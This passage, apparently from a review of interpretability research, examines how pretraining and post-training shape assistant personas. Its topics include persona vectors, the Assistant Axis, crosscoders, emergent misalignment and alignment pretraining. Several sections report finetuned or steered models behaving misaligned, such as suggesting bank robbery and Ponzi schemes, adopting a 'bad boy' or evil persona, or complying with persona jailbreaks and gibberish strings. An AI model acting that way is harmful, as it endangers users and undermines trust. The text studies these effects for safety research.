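The cylindrical hypothesis complicates all of these tests because steering could fail under it even when the geometry is flat and the model has one direction for the concept. Under this hypothesis, the other concepts in the prompt determine whether an imperfect vector works. One could test this by keeping the question about honesty fixed and changing only unrelated details, such as the speaker's profession or the setting. If those changes regularly switched steering between success and failure, a better estimate of the honesty direction would not be enough to make steering reliable.

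## Comparing the same model before, during and after training

To find out when an assistant model acquired a concept, researchers look for it in checkpoints, the copies of the model's weights that developers save during training. Training changes a model gradually, so the spaces of successive checkpoints roughly line up, unlike those of separately trained models. Researchers can therefore take a vector from one checkpoint and add it to the activations of another.

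### Four personas in one pretraining run

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) across 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. The steering vector for such a trait is called a *persona vector*, and researchers also use it to predict how finetuning will shift a model's character.

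Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers couldn't simply tell a checkpoint to be evil. They described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, and had the model continue sentences about Alex, for example after he finds a neighbour's wallet full of cash. Another model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept those that scored well on both, averaged the activations for each version of Alex, and subtracted. They then steered with

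h' = h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer of the steered model. The length of activations changes a lot during pretraining, but with this formula a strength of c = 0.5 always means a push half as long as a typical activation.

The first usable vectors appeared at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. By 21 billion tokens the effect was easy to see. When asked how Alex would deal with business competitors, the steered model wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them, while the unsteered model wrote vaguely about making things nobody else could make. The evil trait reached nearly its full steering effect almost at once, while humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. At the same length, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of two controls, random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels.

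The directions appear too early in training for the instructions in Olmo 3's midtraining data to be their source. They may have formed even earlier, since the method can only find them in a checkpoint that can already write readable text in character.

### Steering from 70 degrees away

The earliest vectors still steer the finished assistant, although their cosine with the vectors from the end of pretraining is only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that each persona keeps the same direction, which pretraining gradually refines. The cosine is too high to be chance, since random vectors in a space this large are almost perpendicular. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar vectors, so the direction turned gradually.

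But a vector can work at this angle without pointing in nearly the same direction as the final one. With c = 0.5, a push along the early vector moves the activation by 0.15 of its typical length along the final vector and by 0.48 perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular part has little effect on the trait, the early vector should act like the final one at about a third of the strength. This fits the finding that vectors from later checkpoints tend to steer the assistant more strongly. It also fits the earlier sycophancy experiment, in which directions about this far from the steering vector produced most of that vector's effect at a matched level of disturbance.

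The perpendicular part may also contribute, because many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed three evil vectors from the final base model, using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. Every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Each vector still raised the evil score on the other two kinds of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was too small to be conclusive. The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil, with the description vector more often producing characters who lash out when challenged and the dialogue vector more often producing characters who justify harm with ideals.

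To distinguish between these explanations, one could take an early vector, subtract its component along the final vector, and steer with the remainder. If the remainder had no effect, the early vector would be a noisy version of the final one. If the remainder still produced evil text, more than one direction would have that effect, and it would be wrong to call either vector "the evil direction".

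### The same vectors after post-training

The researchers also applied the base-model vectors to Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. Supervised finetuning reduced the effect of the impolite vectors, as one might expect from training on polite answers. The effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly during the next stage, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning caused little further reduction.

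The effect of the evil vectors had risen during supervised finetuning before it fell. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but this can't explain the rise in a test where the vectors came from the base model. The finished models also had chat-formatted prompts and separately tuned steering strengths, so small differences between stages may not reflect the model's character.

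These results are good evidence that the old directions remain usable after post-training. They don't show that the assistant relies on those directions when it is rude or flattering, because post-training could have added a second mechanism for the same behaviour without removing the first.

The replication on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from a different developer, was mostly successful. Its earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, already had usable vectors, and most of them steered the finished assistant. However, evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the assistant. This may be partly because the researchers steered less strongly toward evil, at 0.3, compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness. Still, evil formed earliest in Olmo 3 and transferred worst in Apertus, so early formation doesn't guarantee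 that a vector will last.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) went beyond four traits to map many more of the characters a model can enact, using three finished assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions. The researchers discarded answers that were out of character, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

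In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical and artistic characters, such as bards and tricksters, to analysts and reviewers. The default assistant, which the researchers had left out when computing this direction, lay almost at the professional end. On the next nine directions it was well inside the range of the other roles. They then defined the *Assistant Axis* as

v = (average as the default assistant) − (average over all roles)

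which is the basic steering recipe with hundreds of characters as the contrast. It had a cosine above 0.71 with the main direction in each model's middle layer. The main direction does depend on the list of roles, which another language model helped to write. A list with more accountants and fewer leviathans might have given a different one.

Steering along the axis changed how firmly the models kept their usual identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character.

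Lu and colleagues tested in two ways whether the axis existed before post-training. First, they fed the instruction-tuned Gemma's answers to its base model and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models. The base model therefore represents the differences between these characters in much the same way when it processes text about them, although the instruction-tuned model wrote that text.

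In the second test, the researchers took the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant produced more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious purpose, and, for openings about character, more traits like friendly and kind. So the direction already represented something like "helpful professional" before post-training, and post-training apparently added the association with being an AI. Because the researchers chose the direction from the instruction-tuned models, this test doesn't show how prominent it was among the base model's own directions.

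### Drift in conversation

Post-training seems to set a model's default position on the axis without fixing the model there. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The assistants stayed near their default position when helping with code and writing, but moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

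Most of the drift was a response to the latest message rather than a slow slide. The content of the user's message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous one. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away.

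Positions further from the assistant correlated with more harmful answers to a later request (0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone didn't determine how harmful the answers were, since angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To keep models near their default, the researchers used *activation capping*, a form of steering that acts only when needed:

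h' = h + max(τ − h·v, 0)·v

Here v has length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed on the axis. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3 along v to an activation at 2 and nothing to an activation at 6. Capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% when applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same kinds of test, so the benefit may be smaller on new kinds.

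### Emotions in base and instruction-tuned models

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Most earlier tests of emotion in language models used texts with words like "devastated", which a probe can detect even if the model has nothing like a concept of grief. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, instead wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn opposite.

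Probes separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models. Telling eight emotions apart was slightly harder:

| Model | Base (AUC) | Instruction-tuned (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.989 | 0.987 |

Instruction tuning therefore wasn't necessary for any of this, and the base models did slightly better. But scores so close to 1 leave little room to detect an improvement. Each model also had its own probe, so equal scores mean that the information was available in both versions, possibly along different directions.

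The arrangement of the activations changed more than the probe scores did. In Llama-3-8B, texts clustered mainly by whether they contained emotion words before instruction tuning, and mainly by emotion afterward. Gemma-2-9B changed in the opposite direction. All the clusters were weak and the samples were small, so neither change is a sound basis for a theory of finetuning. The changes do show that a probe can keep working when the arrangement of the activations changes.

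### Dictionaries that carry over

Applying a base model's feature dictionary to its finetuned version is a stricter test than training a new probe, because the directions have to stay the same. *Gemma Scope* (2024) ran this test on Gemma 2 9B by having the instruction-tuned model write 1,024 answers and replacing its activations with reconstructions from a dictionary. Predictions were only slightly worse with the base model's dictionary than with one trained on the tuned model. The paper suggests that finetuning mostly changes how strongly existing features are active, and adds some chat features that have little effect on next-token prediction.

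In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers relied on the same kind of transfer in a commercial model. They trained a dictionary of about 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model and used it to analyze chats with post-trained versions.

However, a dictionary can raise the loss of both models by similar amounts and still be poor. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a dictionary from the Gemma 2 2B base model added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each increase means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by more than half. The losses were also measured on web text, which is unlikely to make a chat model behave like an assistant.

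Refusal is a more demanding case because it is much more important in an assistant's behavior than in most web text. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a dictionary trained on the base model reconstructed a Gemma chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86. Further training on chat data raised this to 0.98, reducing the angular error from about 31 degrees to 11. The extra training changed both the model and the kind of text used to train the dictionary, so we can't tell whether the representation of refusal differed between the models or the original dictionary had been trained on too few examples of it.

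### Searching for what finetuning adds

Transfer tests are good at finding what stayed the same. To find what changed, researchers use a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token, it computes one set of feature strengths f and uses them to rebuild both activations:

base ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Each feature has a direction b in the base model and a direction c in the chat model. If b shrinks to zero while c doesn't, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

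Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many such features were artifacts of the training penalty, which is f·(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) for each feature. Suppose a concept has strength f = 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, with one direction each, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't push the crosscoder to represent the concept as shared. The penalty can also erase the base direction of a concept that is present in the base model but weaker there.

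They replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, so splitting a concept in two uses up one more of the allowed features. They also tested whether each supposedly new chat feature was really new by measuring how well it could explain the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test, while most of those from the new version passed.

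Many of the surviving features concern situations an assistant has to handle. Some respond to different reasons for refusing, one to false statements by the user, and one to personal questions. The personal-question feature responded more than three times as strongly to a question about when the model had been scared as to one about when people are scared. About 40% of the features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

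To test whether these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. The half of the features most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions over the first few words of an answer, compared with only 6% for the other half.

Even these features may not be new. A base model might already have a direction for "this statement is false" that is active when characters in a story contradict each other, and finetuning might make it active when a user is wrong. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that responds to new inputs.

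### Abilities that prompts don't yet reach

In a small enough model, researchers can observe an ability forming before ordinary prompts can elicit it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. But when they changed the activations along the colour direction, or gave the prompt an exaggerated colour value, every run could draw small blue circles from about 6,000 steps.

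When the final model's prompt-processing part was transplanted into earlier checkpoints, the combined model began to produce small blue circles at roughly the same point in training as it did with interventions. Later training had apparently connected the prompt to an ability the model already had. With photographs of celebrities, ordinary prompts for women wearing hats never worked within 2 million steps, though interventions did.

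Finetuning could work similarly in language models, by connecting requests to abilities learned in pretraining. But the experiment used image models with two or three hand-picked concepts, and it followed a single training run without separate finetuning. The Olmo 3 study can't confirm the same sequence for personas, because its method can compute a vector only from a checkpoint that already expresses the trait on request.

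### How many dimensions a model uses

A model can keep its old directions while the space as a whole changes shape. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with the *effective rank*,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the activations' variation along the i-th main direction. Four equal shares give 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

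During pretraining, the effective rank of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and then usually shrank again. During the growth phase, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Most of the improvement on trivia questions came in the final phase, as the rank shrank. Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a tiny mathematical model when some tokens were much more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens.

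Post-training changed the rank again. In a Llama-based assistant, supervised finetuning and preference tuning raised it, and reinforcement learning lowered it. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved more mathematics problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have selected among solutions the model could already find, making it more reliable but somewhat less varied.

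The increase in rank during the earlier stages fits the idea of choosing a region less well, because a model confined to a smaller part of its space should use fewer dimensions. However, Li and colleagues measured the rank on web text, so the increase concerns how an assistant represents ordinary documents, not its own conversations. The rank also does not show which concepts the dimensions represent. It would stay the same if the whole space were rotated, or if one concept were replaced with another that varied equally.

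### The easiest representations to find

The persona study covers two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and even the Assistant Axis comes from open models with at most 70 billion. The choice of concepts also favours the selection claim. Villains, flatterers, rude people and grieving widows are common on the web, so it would be surprising if a base model did not represent them. Humour, which probably requires the most skill of the traits, was the slowest to develop in Olmo 3.

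Marks and colleagues, who defend the selection view for personas, worry that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find inherited ones even if many others existed. Most of the methods above are open to this bias. A dictionary learned from the base model can only contain that model's features, and contrasting texts about evil and kindness can only reveal concepts that someone thought to write about.

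The crosscoder results suggest that this method misses much of what training changes. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that Minder and colleagues' crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference from the base model as the part it could reconstruct. Crosscoders can also easily miss the effects of narrow finetuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduced a version that reserves features for differences between the two models. This version found a feature behind the trained behaviour in all ten finetuned models tested, while the best older crosscoder method found such a feature in only six.

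Studies of abilities also have mixed results. Marks and colleagues cite work in which small models finetuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch, and other work in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Comparing checkpoints can show when a concept appears, but researchers have to change the pretraining text to find out what would have happened if it had lacked that concept.

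## Experiments that change the training data

The most developed form of the selection claim, which Marks and colleagues call the *persona selection model*, predicts the effects of changing the training text. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022.

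The account is mainly about dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do among the things it can do, such as whether it warns a user about a security hole. Being able to find the hole is a skill, and both depend on having some concept of a security hole. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training could select a disposition and still have to teach a skill. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it. In their view, the model then learns that the Assistant is someone who knows that syntax.

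### What an answer implies about the character

The persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example gives answer y to request x, the probability of each character changes roughly by Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 90% that the Assistant is a careful programmer, 9% that it is a careless one and 1% that it is a saboteur. When a user asks for ordinary code, these characters leave a security hole 1%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. After one training example with a hole, the probabilities change to about 26%, 51% and 23%. After a second, the saboteur is the most likely character, at 63%. A saboteur would also do harm outside programming, so training on these examples should change the model's behaviour elsewhere. If the user had asked for insecure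 code, all three characters would have supplied it, and the probabilities would have stayed the same.

The prediction depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If careless programmers also left holes 80% of the time, the saboteur's probability could never rise above 10%, however many examples the model saw, and the model would mostly become sloppy. (That 10% would still be ten times the starting probability.) Because the account could have fit a range of results, explaining a result afterward is less impressive than predicting it in advance.

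### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that finetuning on insecure code can cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas, and named the effect *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

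*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the finetuned models on 44 unrelated prompts, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

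Finetuning made a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests about as misaligned as the version that had. This suggests that the misalignment did not come just from finetuning wearing away that training, a possibility that also complicates the experiments that induce misalignment by steering. The researchers then tested whether the models had copied a malicious tone from the wrong answers they were trained on, which a model had written on instruction. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers and supplied only a score, so it had no example answers to copy. Misalignment still emerged, and in some of its written reasoning the model mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

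Misalignment appeared only when a substantial share of the training data was bad, 25% for health answers and 75% for code. It was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Because so few examples could hardly teach a model good conduct from scratch, they probably restored a disposition it already had. However, all the wrong answers were synthetic. Finetuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

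### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what finetuning changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers applied their base-model feature dictionary to the model before and after. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on the test prompts, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents and to jailbreaks that assign the model a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. The steering strength was limited so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. In the main comparison, the rise in the feature's activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

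This is good evidence that finetuning acts through something the model learned in pretraining. If finetuning had built a separate mechanism, subtracting a feature from pretraining should have had less effect. However, steering the model strongly away from villainy might mask a second mechanism.

However, finetuning does more than select a single villainous persona. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Each finetuned model had its own pattern of misbehaviour, and none matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature.

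Persona vectors make a similar measurement without a dictionary. Marks and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt all moved activations along the same vectors. If v is such a vector with length 1, the shift from finetuning is

v·(average activation after − average activation before)

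A researcher can also estimate the shift before training by running the original model on the proposed training answers and on its own answers to the same questions. If its own answers average 1 along the evil vector and the training answers average 4, training on the proposed answers will probably make the model more evil. This method only works for traits that already have a vector.

Feature activity can also give an early warning of misalignment. In the mixture experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

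### Birds, Terminators and inoculation

Archaic bird names are a less ambiguous clue to character than insecure code. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model trained to use such names answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example saying that the United States has 38 states. A loss of restraint can't explain this, nor can a general tendency to give wrong answers, since 38 was once the right number. Marks and colleagues also describe a model trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. It behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place. The training answers were all benign, so the evil behaviour must have come from what the model had learned about the character in pretraining.

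A model can learn a behaviour from training on descriptions of it, without any examples. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

In *inoculation prompting*, researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the prompt to ask for it explicitly, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. The persona selection model explains this easily, since writing insecure code on request is evidence only of a willingness to follow instructions. The result can also be explained without characters, because a model that already writes insecure code when asked has little to learn from the examples, so training changes it less. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training on innocent requests for insecure code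 that the original model usually fails to carry out. The model would then have plenty to learn, but the examples would still be no evidence of malice, so only the second explanation would predict broad misalignment.

### More text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

If the Assistant draws on characters in the pretraining text, changing how AI systems behave in that text should change the Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

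The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, and told the models to answer as an AI assistant. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks, and the researchers had written the synthetic documents around only the article scenarios. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
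|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the better test because each article scenario had nearly 3,000 documents about similar situations for each kind of behaviour, so a model could succeed there by remembering what the AI did. The benefit of the positive documents carried over to the textbook scenarios, but the harm from the negative ones did not.

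Differences remained after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra text about *misaligned* AI also did better than the ordinary one, which a simple self-fulfilling prophecy would not explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. In that case, the documents would have given the model a clearer concept of misalignment, and post-training would have determined whether it tended to act on that concept.

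OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* provides some support for this interpretation. The researchers trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, either positive or negative. They then trained both versions, and a third without the documents, with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training. On the original scenarios, the three models still differed in the expected order, though by less. In ordinary chat, the models trained on either kind of document had alignment scores as high as the third model's or higher, and the kind of document made little difference on most tests. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if more of them were included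 from the start.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's alignment. Its example is Claude 4, which behaves mostly like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. Post-training could still have this effect by selecting a character the model learned in pretraining, even if that character started out unlikely. By Bayes' rule, seven examples that each favour a character two to one are enough to overcome odds of 100 to 1 against it, so many thousands of post-training examples could outweigh the starting probabilities.

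None of these experiments removes a concept completely. Tice and colleagues filtered out about 9% of the pretraining data but deliberately kept basic knowledge of AI, and the remaining text still described people who deceive others or seek power. A model can apply what it learned about a lying politician to an AI, much as representations of the months still formed a loop after researchers deleted every sentence that named two months.

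### A character written into pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added first-person comments from the desired assistant to the pretraining text. They wrote a constitution of values and had another model use it to write comments on about 10% of the documents. Each comment followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies in chat. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the text.

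They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, with the comments throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, in both or in neither. All the models were then finetuned on the same 300,000 conversations. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with comments throughout chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the one without comments. Adding the comments only in the final stage brought no such improvement, but it did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

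The timing result seems to conflict with that of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from documents added in the last 1% of base-model training. The difference may come from the tests, because they compared timings on scenarios that resembled their documents, whereas these dilemmas were further from the training text. Chance could also have contributed, since each team trained only one model per condition at its main scale.

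A smaller test gives the clearest evidence for selection. The finetuning answers sometimes cited articles of the constitution, and Minder and colleagues removed every example that cited a particular article. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited the removed article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never cited it. The assistant was therefore using material that had appeared only in pretraining, in another part of the text.

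Finetuning has to connect the assistant to a character in the pretraining data. The improvement on the dilemmas depended on finetuning answers written in the same style as the comments, and most of it disappeared with ordinary answers to the same prompts. Minder and colleagues call this necessary match *persona binding*.

They conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". This goes beyond their evidence, since they tried only one supervised stage of post-training on small models. They also leave open whether persona binding would survive reinforcement learning. Varying the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% had little effect on results for the dilemmas, but those examples were mainly about refusing harmful requests.

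### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Evidence about dispositions leaves open whether post-training can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

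1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented case with two problems shows how reinforcement learning can help with few attempts but hurt with many, as it did for the Llama-based assistant in the study of effective rank:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

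Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

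With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is correct too, and by this measure reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions by hand. Of 25 hard school-level problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution, about the same as for the trained model. They also found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' advantage on mathematics.

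Standard methods can also stall because they train the model by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need a new approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can get around this limit.

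The best evidence for new skills comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew all the data the model had been trained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small model on single steps for rewriting strings of letters. With the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", for example, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then rewarded the model for reducing long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step on hard problems.

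The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts, mostly by inventing valid shortcuts such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. They tested it on problems too long to solve step by step, with 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, always using a valid shortcut. Its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that training had neither shown nor required.

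The output limit exaggerates the gap, because the starting models might have solved many of these problems one step at a time if given more room. But learning a shortcut is still gaining a skill, even if the longer method was already available. Pretraining also mattered, because the shortcuts developed reliably only when the pretraining text contained chains of reducing steps. The same proportion of reducing steps was not enough when they followed one another less often. The evidence on skills therefore favours a weaker claim than selection, namely that pretraining supplies the parts and reinforcement learning can combine them into something new.

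Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of an answer account for the benefit of reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered about 90% of the improvement. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its success rate to 13.2%.

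The opening word looks like almost pure selection, since it contains no mathematics. The rest is harder to interpret, because a small number of tokens can contain considerable skill. Solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 of them. Even with only two options per choice, that is 250 bits, far more than it takes to select one stored ability. A simple rule might have produced the same choices, but the rules that Zhang and colleagues tried, such as inserting "Wait" at fixed points, did not work as well.

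All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and modest amounts of training. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Behaviour that fits no character

Assistants also do things that hardly any character would do. Marks and colleagues give examples such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or contradicting themselves twice about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Strings of near-gibberish can also make models comply with harmful requests. They reply that an author may write a character badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps the author didn't know any better. This reply is reasonable for arithmetic, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because one can attribute almost any strange behaviour to the model playing the character badly.

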